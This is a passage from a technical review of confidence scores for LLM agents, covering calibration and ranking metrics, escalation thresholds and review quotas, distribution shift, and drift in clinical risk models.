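*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether such scores reflect anything besides the length of the run. It replaced GPT-5.1's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1 and combined those instead. On ALFWorld, the random numbers had an AUROC of 0.92 and the real confidences 0.91. One divided by the number of steps did better than either, at 0.96. Failed runs were longer, so any score that falls with length looks good at predicting failure.

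(The paper defines the combined score as a geometric mean, which would remove most of the effect of length. But the ECE of the random scores was 0.565 when 57.5% of runs succeeded, so those scores must have been close to zero. A plain product of many random numbers would be, while their geometric mean would be nearly 0.4.)

Across five models and five sets of tasks, Matsnev found that stated confidence was consistently too high. For GPT-5.1, ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. The paper concludes that the scores can't serve as probabilities without recalibration but are useful for ranking, though its results support using them for ranking on only some of the tasks. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's confidence at the final step had an AUROC of 0.86 for online shopping and 0.85 on ALFWorld, but 0.42 on simulations of real websites, slightly worse than random order.

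At each step, the agent estimated the probability that the whole task would succeed. Lin and colleagues compared this stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. The baseline was a simple model fitted to runs with known outcomes. The HotpotQA tasks in the table are questions that the agent answers by looking up articles.

| Task and model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | ECE, stated | ECE, step number |
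|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On HotpotQA, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number is clearly better, because successful runs finish early and failing runs continue towards the 50-step limit. For Llama, even reversing the order of the stated confidences would give an AUROC of only 0.71.

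In August 2026, Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its ECE was about twice as high, at 0.248. Its runs were so short that the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and this time stated confidence did better. An operator therefore has to test, for each task and model, whether stated confidence adds anything to the step number.

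The errors in stated confidence also change during a run. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single recalibration map for all steps reduced the overall ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. The operator could fit separate maps for early and late steps, as for billing and technical questions in the previous section, though few runs may last long enough to provide data for the late map.

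This drift can also put a review queue in the wrong order. On ALFWorld, Llama's average estimate rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to over 0.8 in the last ten, while the success rate of the runs still going fell. A queue that sorts all active runs together would therefore tend to put new runs ahead of runs that are about to fail. Comparing each run only with others at the same stage would avoid this mistake.

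Confidence may also fall too late to be useful. When Qwen3.5-9B made its first mistake on ALFWorld, its confidence in that action averaged 0.86. The agent undid the damage in about 60% of the runs with a mistake, but by then it had usually used too many of its 50 steps to finish the task. Only 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded.

### Training a score on whole runs

An operator with access to token probabilities can train a model to score confidence from the whole run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features of each run, including how token probabilities changed between steps, how much they varied within a step and how many steps the run took. They fitted a model that predicts success from a weighted sum of these features.

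On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this reduced the ECE from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71. An operator would benefit whether they used the score's value or its rank. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The trained score's Brier score of 0.09 suggests that the agent answered about one question in ten correctly. Giving every answer a score of 0.1 would be nearly as well calibrated and have about the same Brier score.

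The features include the number of steps, so some of the improvement in ranking could come from run length. Comparing the trained score with a baseline that uses only the number of steps would show how much.

### When the agent decides whether to escalate

Some operators leave the decision to the agent by asking it whether to act or escalate, so the agent applies its own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models, using predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, abusive comments and film preferences. They gave each model a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got a loan. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it. A line fitted to the results gave the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

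This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so the fitted line stayed above a 50% escalation rate even at perfect accuracy. By the cost rule, a threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% is right if it costs 11 times as much. The prompts for this test did not mention costs, so the cost ratio implied by each threshold in effect came from the model.

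The team also estimated each model's implied estimate of its own accuracy. They measured how often the model escalated without the hint, then looked up the hint accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations (66%). GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

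This method infers a model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. It assumes that removing the hint changes only that estimate and not the model's willingness to escalate. Some models' escalation rates went up and down as the hint's accuracy increased, so a single rate could match several accuracies. The 66% is therefore less direct evidence of overconfidence than the comparisons of stated confidence with results.

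Telling a model the costs of errors and reviews helped most when the model also reasoned more. An error cost four times as much as a review, so the model should have escalated whenever its confidence was below 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 65% of the time with neither aid, 76% when told the costs, 73% with more reasoning and 87% with both. For Qwen3.5-9B, neither aid made much difference alone, but together they raised the figure from 62% to 79%.

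Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost and comparing it with the cost of a review. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which wasn't in its training data. Without the hint, it did the same arithmetic with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice only 48–68% of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio.

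The training taught the model to use a probability but didn't give it a reliable one. An operator with a calibrated score can make the same comparison with a line of code.

### Ties in stated confidence

Language models tend to repeat a few round numbers as confidence scores, which makes it harder to adjust either kind of policy. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to judge whether about 870 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Its confidence took only eight different values, and over half the scores were exactly 95%. They found similar clustering on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

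A small change to a literal threshold can therefore cause a large change in workload. Reviewing everything below 95% sends 40% of the sentences to a person. Raising the threshold to 96% adds all the sentences scored exactly 95%, so the share rises to about 90% or more.

A quota lets the operator choose the workload, but the score gives no basis for choosing among tied outputs. Suppose the team reviews 30% of the sentences, or 261. Only 205 sentences score below 90%, and the next 140 are tied at 90%. The published accuracies imply that about 7 of these 140 are wrong. The team has to pick its remaining 56 reviews from the tied sentences at random, so on average it catches fewer than three of the seven errors.

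Merdjanovska and colleagues reduce ties by using the probabilities of the digits. Their score is

Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d)

where each sum runs over the digits from 0 to 9. For example, suppose the model writes "95" but had given the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, with the second digit certain to be 5. The score is 10 × 8.8 + 5 = 93. This produced 630 different values on the film reviews without another run of the model. It requires access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

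In the paper's example, the target is at least 98% accuracy on the accepted sentences. With the original scores, setting aside 23.6% of the sentences gives only 97.9% accuracy, and the next available threshold sets aside 39.7%. The new score meets the target with 28.1% set aside.

However, choosing at random among the tied sentences would do at least as well. The policy could accept all 524 sentences scored 95% or higher and a random 116 of the 140 scored 90%. On average, this would give about 13 errors in 640 accepted sentences, or 98% accuracy, while setting aside only 26% of the sentences. Franc and colleagues include this kind of random choice at the threshold in their best policies. Across the four datasets, the new score raised the average AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670, so its extra values add little information about which answers are wrong.

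Ties can also distort published comparisons. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence scores by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of outputs set aside. Agreement between four repeated answers ranked first when they joined the points with straight lines and last when they used steps. Many answers tie at full agreement, and setting some of those aside at random doesn't improve accuracy. But accuracy is conventionally counted as 100% when every output is set aside, and a straight line to that point falsely shows accuracy rising as tied answers are removed.

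The AUROC formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper gives tied confidences no credit instead of half. If they calculated the scores that way, an agent that always states 90% would score 0 rather than 0.5, and some of the low ranking scores could reflect ties from rounded confidences rather than a wrong order.

### Similar calibration and ranking, different decisions

Two models can have nearly the same ECE and ranking results and still lead to very different losses under a literal policy. Wu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) to measure this. They imagine a user who accepts an answer if its confidence s is at least t and withholds it otherwise. Accepting a correct answer scores 1, accepting a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t), and withholding, which corresponds to review, scores 0. Relative to accepting a correct answer, withholding loses 1 and accepting a wrong answer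 loses 1/(1 − t). At t = 0.95, these losses are 1 and 20, the same as for a review and an error in the earlier example.

BAS averages the result over all values of t from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence s is accepted at every threshold up to s, so its contribution is

- correct answer: ∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s
- wrong answer: ∫₀ˢ −t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer contributes −1.40 to BAS at a confidence of 0.9 and −5.91 at 0.999. Wu and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected BAS by reporting its true probability of being correct.

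On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy (19% and 20%), ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and area under the risk–coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74), but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1, which lowers BAS sharply but hardly affects the other measures. The similar risk–coverage areas suggest that an operator with a review quota would do about equally well with either model. An operator who accepts every answer with confidence above 99% would let more errors through with Llama.

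The difference may matter less at an operator's own threshold. If the operator accepts every answer with confidence above 0.95, wrong answers at 0.96 and 0.999 do the same harm, but they contribute −2.26 and −5.91 to BAS, respectively. Someone who knows what errors and reviews cost should calculate the total at the corresponding threshold instead of averaging over all thresholds. The paper also lets users give some thresholds more weight than others.

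BAS also depends heavily on how a model is asked for its confidence. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama for three possible answers with a probability for each, and used the most likely one, its BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Accuracy and the risk–coverage area stayed about the same, so the improvement came mainly from less extreme confidence values.

Recalibrating the original scores raised Llama's BAS further, to 0.024, and cut its ECE from 68.1% to 1.5%. Withholding every answer gives a BAS of 0, but giving every answer the same confidence of 19.4%, Llama's overall accuracy, gives 0.020. So the recalibrated scores were hardly more useful for these decisions than the overall accuracy alone.

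## Which reading survives a change in the inputs?

GPT-4o's stated confidence was well calibrated on medical exam questions but far too high on SimpleQA, so an operator who had checked the scores only on the exam questions would have no reason to distrust them. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in use and those used to set the score or threshold.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of change in a classifier's inputs. In the first, the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In the second, the right answer is one the classifier cannot give. If a tool sorts messages into five departments and the company opens a sixth, the tool sends every message for the new department to the wrong place, however confident it is.

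For an escalation policy, the cause of a change in the inputs matters less than its effect on the relation between scores and errors. A change can make the scores' values unreliable, their order unreliable, or both.

### Errors become more common but look the same

Suppose the share of wrong outputs rises from 5% to 20%, but wrong outputs still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do correct ones. By Bayes' rule,

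odds of error at a score = overall odds of error × (frequency of the score among wrong outputs / its frequency among correct outputs)

Only the overall odds of error have changed, from 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 to 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the odds of error at every score are 4.75 times as high. An output with a stated error risk of 4% used to have odds of 0.042 and now has odds of 0.198, which is a risk of 16.5%.

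Multiplying all the odds by the same number keeps the outputs in the same order. AUROC doesn't change either, because it depends only on how the scores of correct outputs compare with those of wrong ones. A review quota lets more errors through than before, but no other way of using these scores to choose the same number of outputs would let fewer through.

A policy that takes the stated risk literally and accepts outputs below 5% now accepts some with a true risk of almost 20%. To restore the 5% limit, the operator has to lower the stated-risk threshold to about 1.1%, which means raising the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.989.

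A cut-off chosen to meet a promised error rate fails too, even if the operator never treated the score as a probability. The odds of error among accepted outputs also rise by a factor of 4.75, so an error rate of 1% becomes 4.6%.

This change is the easiest to fix because the operator has to estimate only one new number, the overall error rate. By grading 200 random outputs, the operator could estimate a rate of 20% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, then correct every score with the formula above.

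### More hard inputs, with accurate scores

Suppose more of the inputs are hard, but each score still corresponds to the same probability of being correct. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, 600 had a 0.99 probability of being correct, 250 had 0.90 and 150 had 0.60. If those counts change to 300, 350 and 350, the expected number of errors rises from 91 to 178.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted outputs | Total cost |
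|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either policy, old mix | 400 | 6 | 1% | 520 |
| Threshold of 0.95, new mix | 700 | 3 | 1% | 760 |
| Quota of 400, new mix | 400 | 33 | 5.5% | 1,060 |

When the inputs get harder, the literal policy correctly sends more outputs to review, while the quota still sends the lowest-scoring 400, however good or bad the batch is. When the inputs get easier, the quota wastes reviews. With a mix of 900, 60 and 40, the literal policy sends 100 outputs to review, and the quota adds 300 that are each 99% likely to be correct. The total cost is 280 under the literal policy and 520 under the quota.

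However, an ordinal policy doesn't have to use a quota. If the operator had stored the score that cut off the bottom 40% of the old batch and kept applying it, the policy would also have reviewed 700 outputs from the new batch. It would then have responded to the change in inputs as the threshold did, but it would also have shared the threshold's weakness when the meaning of the scores changes.

The literal policy requires 700 reviews, but the team may have time for only 400. If the team reviews 400 of the 700 in no particular order and lets the rest through, it catches 100 of the 175 errors in the queue, and 78 errors take effect in total. If it reviews the 400 with the lowest scores instead, the total is 33. The team can use the values to see that its workload has grown, but it needs the order to decide which outputs to review when it can't review them all.

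A promise about the average error rate can also fail, even though every score is still accurate. The upper two groups together stayed within a 5% limit with the old mix of inputs, but with the new mix they have 38 errors in 650 outputs, or 5.8%.

Salem and colleagues produced this kind of failure with real models. They set a single threshold for a 10% error limit using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score, which might have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score instead, the figures were 31% and 36%.

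Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty reduced these failures to between 0% and 2% of trials. But separate thresholds can also reduce failures just by accepting fewer answers. In a further test, a single threshold that accepted as few answers as the paper's full method kept each difficulty group within the limit about as reliably.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

In early 2020, hospitals saw how a fixed threshold can affect workload. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high enough. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that a threshold of 6 would generate, with at most one per patient per day.

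| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the first of these weeks to the second, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

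Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That would explain the higher share of patients with alerts even if the scores were as accurate as before. But the study didn't measure accuracy, so the increase could also have come from the model mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis.

A quota would have limited the workload, but it could have been dangerous. If the hospitals had kept issuing alerts for the same share of patients as before the pandemic, they would have had about 620 alerts a day, a third fewer than before, even though the average patient was sicker.

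Choosing a threshold remains a problem even when the ranking is good. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but staff still had to handle many alerts, few of which were correct. Performance also varied widely between institutions, and the study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

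### Pooling different tasks

A score can rank outputs perfectly within each of two tasks and still rank them badly when the tasks share a queue. Suppose an agent writes 200 invoices and 200 contracts, and half of each are wrong. Correct invoices score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8, while correct contracts score 0.7 and wrong ones 0.6.

AUROC is 1 for invoices and contracts separately. In the combined queue, every correct contract scores lower than every wrong invoice. Such pairs make up a quarter of all pairs of a correct output and a wrong one, so the combined AUROC is 0.75. If the team reviews the lowest-scoring 200 of the 400 outputs, it reviews all the contracts, finds 100 errors and misses all 100 wrong invoices. Reviewing the lowest-scoring half of each task would catch all 200 errors.

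This matters when an agent takes on new work. An operator who tested the score on invoices alone would have found a perfect ranking, and adding contracts would spoil that ranking without changing any invoice's score. Separate cut-offs for the two document types, here 0.85 and 0.65, or separate recalibration maps would fix the problem.

Pooling easy and hard questions can also make a ranking look better than it is. Suppose an agent answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 10% accuracy, and scores every easy answer 0.9 and every hard one 0.1. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the AUROC over all 200 answers is 0.90. Within each group the AUROC is 0.5, because every answer has the same score.

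If the agent later gets only hard questions, the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.50, although the score for each type of question is as accurate as before. A quota would then choose outputs to review at random, while a literal policy would still correctly review everything. A high AUROC on a varied test set is therefore weak evidence that the score will rank outputs well on a narrower set of inputs.

### When the score stops tracking correctness

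In the worst case, correct and wrong outputs get the same scores. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports this for specialist medical questions. When the language model seems unsure, the system in the paper looks up medical documents and asks the model again instead of sending the question to a person, but the decision is otherwise the same as in an escalation policy. The confidence score is the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions of each type.

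| Questions | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| General health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The score ranked answers well on the two easier sets, where looking things up made little difference, but no better than chance on the specialist questions, where looking things up helped most.

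She and colleagues tried to repair the score. One of their methods draws on work by Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that the order of confidence scores holds up better than their values when the inputs change. Another gives more weight to the scores of questions that resemble the licensing exam. The best result was an AUROC of 0.507, which is close to chance. The order of the scores had no information left to preserve, and knowing that a question is unlike the exam doesn't help to predict whether the model will get it right. The weighting method also reduced the AUROC on the health and biology questions from 0.891 to 0.160.

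Guessing could explain part of the failure. The specialist questions have ten options each, so random guesses would be right 10% of the time. If Qwen knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, only about 27 of its 74 correct answers would reflect knowledge. No score can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a score that perfectly identified the known answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.68. The measured AUROC is still well below that, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.43 to 0.58.

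Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the larger models. The team asked five of them to state their confidence on 200 specialist questions. Their accuracy was between 31% and 58%, but their AUROC ranged from 0.408 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus, which had reached 0.869 on the licensing exam. Stated confidence ranked answers poorly even on the exam for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, so the specialist questions weren't the main problem for those two.

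The paper describes scores with a high AUROC as "well calibrated", but AUROC measures only their order. The paper doesn't report whether the values still matched the model's accuracy on the specialist questions. The values could have been low on nearly all of those questions, in which case a threshold that took them literally would have worked much better than the AUROC suggests.

She and colleagues recommend relying on confidence only in fields where someone has validated the score, and looking up documents for every question in other fields. In effect, this replaces the individual scores in an unvalidated field with one judgement about the whole field. If an audit shows that 15% of specialist answers are correct, an operator can give them all a score of 0.15, and a literal policy will correctly send them all to review.

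Rabanser and Papernot report that selection also gets worse when images change. They tested classifiers on CIFAR-10C, which adds corruptions such as blur to ordinary photographs, and on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue images from a different hospital. As the changes became more severe, accuracy among the accepted images fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved.

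They say that calibration and ranking both typically degrade in such cases. But a growing gap doesn't prove that the ranking got worse, because lower accuracy can widen the gap even when the order is random. The results do show that a cut-off chosen on the original images will accept more errors than intended. Comparing AUROC before and after the change would give better evidence about the ranking.

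### Telling the changes apart

An operator can often identify the type of change by grading a random sample at each score. The table shows the expected results for the three scores in the batch of 1,000.

| Score | Accuracy before | If the odds of error rise 4.75 times | If there are only more hard inputs | If the score stops tracking correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 99% | 82% |
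| 0.90 | 90% | 65% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 24% | 60% | 82% |

(The 82% is only an example. What matters is that accuracy is the same at every score.)

With 100 graded outputs at each score, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 90% from 65%. The sample has to include outputs that the policy would accept. If the agent does several tasks, the operator needs a separate table for each, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the combined figures.

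### When nobody can look at the new inputs

Privacy rules sometimes prevent this kind of audit. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, studied this problem for guardrails, which are filters that decide whether a message to an AI system is an attack or contains harmful material. The operator sees the guardrail's decision but can't read the messages. A second model, trained on public datasets with known answers, therefore estimates the probability that the decision was correct.

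To simulate a change in inputs, the team trained each of these correctness models on 12 datasets and tested it on a 13th, then repeated this until every dataset had been the test set. They compared five types of correctness model on three guardrails, for 15 combinations.

None of the 15 combinations was well calibrated on the unseen datasets. Their average ECE ranged from 0.206 to 0.354, and their average AUROC from 0.554 to 0.781. The best combination on both measures used Microsoft's Phi-4 to check GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a guardrail that was right 69% of the time.

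The order of the scores was still useful. Without ranking, the three guardrails had average error rates, over all levels of coverage, of between 0.33 and 0.44. Ranking by the best scores lowered this to between 0.17 and 0.22. With a 10% limit on errors, the operator could have accepted 24–36% of decisions. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that operators should use the scores to rank decisions, not to estimate the guardrail's accuracy in use.

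This is the best evidence here that confidence scores can keep their order after a change in the inputs, even when their values become unreliable. However, the team set the cut-offs for the 10% limit using the correct answers for the test data, which an operator who can't read the messages doesn't have. That operator could send the lowest-scoring decisions to a stronger automated checker, but couldn't promise an error rate for the rest.

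The curves of error rate against coverage also combine all 13 datasets, so some of the improvement could come from recognising which datasets are hard for the guardrail. The AUROC figures are a better test of ranking within one new type of input, because the team calculated them separately for each dataset and then averaged them. These figures vary widely, and when Llama-3.1-8B checked Qwen3Guard, the AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance.

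The ranking also got worse when the correctness model didn't have access to the text of the messages. One version used only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each message. With a 10% error limit, it could accept 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and under 2% of the other two guardrails' decisions.

### Trained confidence on new subjects

Values don't always fail before order does. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model, using only maths problems with numerical answers, to state its confidence before and after reasoning. They then tested it on other subjects. The table shows the results for its confidence after reasoning.

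| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 82% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 58% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

On GPQA, the values held up almost perfectly even though accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, while the ranking got somewhat worse. On TriviaQA, the ranking was better than on the maths problems, but the ECE was five times as high. An operator who tested only one of these subjects could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which reading to trust. GPQA has only 198 questions, so its AUROC is fairly uncertain.

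Both measures were worst on SimpleQA, where a fixed review quota would let through mostly wrong answers even if confidence ranked them perfectly. If people review the lowest-scoring 40% of answers, the other 60% take effect. Only 5% of all answers are correct, so at least 92% of those that take effect are wrong. The confidence values are inaccurate, but they still give some indication that many answers are wrong. With an accuracy of 5% and an ECE of 0.399, average confidence can't be higher than 45%, so a threshold of 0.95 would send at least half of the answers to review.

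### Carrying a recalibration map to new data

Recalibration can help on new inputs even if the map is no longer quite right, but it can also do harm. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, fitted maps on one set of questions and used them on another. They ask the model each question twice and learn how often the two answers agree at each score. They assume agreement is a reasonable substitute for correctness, so they don't need graded answers.

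They applied it to two scores, the average token probability and a learned score that predicts agreement from the model's internal activations. The table shows the ECE on the new questions, averaged over several models.

| Change | Token probability, raw | Token probability, recalibrated | Learned score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Between two maths datasets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
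| Between three question-answering datasets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

Recalibrating the token probabilities reduced the error in two cases out of three, but made the scores worse between the maths datasets. A likely reason is that raw scores are usually too high, so lowering them tends to help, but a recalibration map fitted on harder questions can lower them too far for easier ones. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets.

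None of this affects a quota that sorts by the raw score. An operator who uses one therefore risks little by trying a map on new data, as long as nobody relies on the map's values until an audit confirms them.

### Moving a threshold to new inputs

A stored threshold can fail by being too strict as well as too loose. Salem and colleagues set thresholds for a 10% error limit on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in many subjects, and then applied them to easier science questions. Llama-3.1-8B's threshold accepted 29% of the model's answers, whereas one fitted on the science questions would have accepted about 70%. The thresholds for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B accepted nothing. The error limit was not exceeded, but people would have had to review many correct answers.

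Setting a confidence threshold on easy questions and applying it to hard ones is risky. When the team did this with Qwen, using another model's score to define difficulty, 23% of the accepted answers were wrong.

A change in the instructions can have the same effect as a change in the questions. Asking Qwen to reason step by step raised the error rate among accepted answers from 7.3% to 20.3% under the old threshold. Salem and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning spreads out the model's probabilities, which lowers its confidence. That would account for the fall in the share of answers accepted, from 87% to 67%, but lower confidence alone should have reduced the error rate among them. The same score must therefore have corresponded to a lower chance of being correct. A new threshold, fitted on answers written with the new instructions, brought the error rate down to 6.7% and accepted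 36% of answers.

Fitting a new threshold doesn't take many graded answers, but there is a minimum. The table shows the share of science answers that Llama's new threshold accepted.

| Graded science answers | Fitted on these answers alone | Fitted on these and the old MMLU-Pro answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

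With 25 answers, the method can't accept anything, because even an error-free sample only bounds the error rate at 11%. With 100 or more, the operator does much better by discarding the old data. Adding the old answers also removes the guarantee, since they no longer resemble the ones the policy will apply to.

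## What happens when the model is updated and the recalibration goes stale?

A new threshold fitted on a hundred graded answers works until something changes again. A company may update the model behind an agent, the operator may rewrite the prompt or add a tool, or customers may slowly start asking about different things. Any of these changes can make a recalibration map or a stored cut-off wrong, because both are based on how often outputs at a given score used to be correct. A review quota doesn't rely on past accuracy in this way, but it still depends on the scores ranking outputs correctly, and an update can change the ranking too.

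An operator has to measure the calibration of each new model version because developers rarely publish it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the reports on major models released after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics in any of them.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a check that needs no graded answers. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same saved requests and counts how many get a different outcome, such as review instead of acceptance. Suppose both versions escalate 400 of 1,000 requests, but 150 requests leave the review queue and 150 others enter it. The escalation rate is unchanged, yet 30% of the outcomes are different. The check identifies requests to inspect, but it can't show which version made the better choices.

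*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known answers and rerunning the model on them whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change. The operator also needs recent examples, because a fixed set won't reveal a slow change in the items the model receives.

### The record from clinical prediction

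Medicine has the longest record of how risk scores perform over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of kidney-injury models built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals. Up to 2012, their c-statistic (the same measure as AUROC) stayed near 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

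EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted further. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Recalibrating the score at the start wouldn't have helped for long. Multiplying every risk by 4.1/5.6 would have lowered the final prediction from 7.6% to 5.6%, still twice the actual rate.

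Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, found a similar pattern in US health surveys. They trained a model on 2016 data to predict who had lost at least six permanent teeth. By 2024, its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ECE had risen from 0.007 to 0.035, and it predicted 27% more cases than there were. Someone monitoring only the Brier score would have missed this, because the score improved from 0.094 to 0.090. Severe tooth loss had fallen from 20.2% to 16.3% of respondents, which reduced the score's uncertainty term from 0.161 to 0.136.

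Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than ranking to changes of time and place. Ranking can also get worse. In a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on new patients. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

Drift in confidence values doesn't always worsen decisions. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals. AUROC did not change significantly over the years, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. Net benefit, which credits correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones, did not differ significantly at the thresholds of interest.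 This is plausible, since a bias changes a decision only when it moves a case across the threshold. But sepsis and delirium each affected only about 1–2% of patients, so the study could have missed a modest loss.

Recalibration usually comes late. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) note that EuroSCORE II appeared about 13 years after the original. They also point out that a new model can be out of date on its first day. If the outcome rate changes steadily over five years of data, a model fitted to those data is calibrated to the rate at the midpoint. Similarly, if an agent's error rate fell steadily from 10% to 4% over six months, a recalibration map fitted to all six months would imply an error rate of about 7%.

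### Level drift and structural drift

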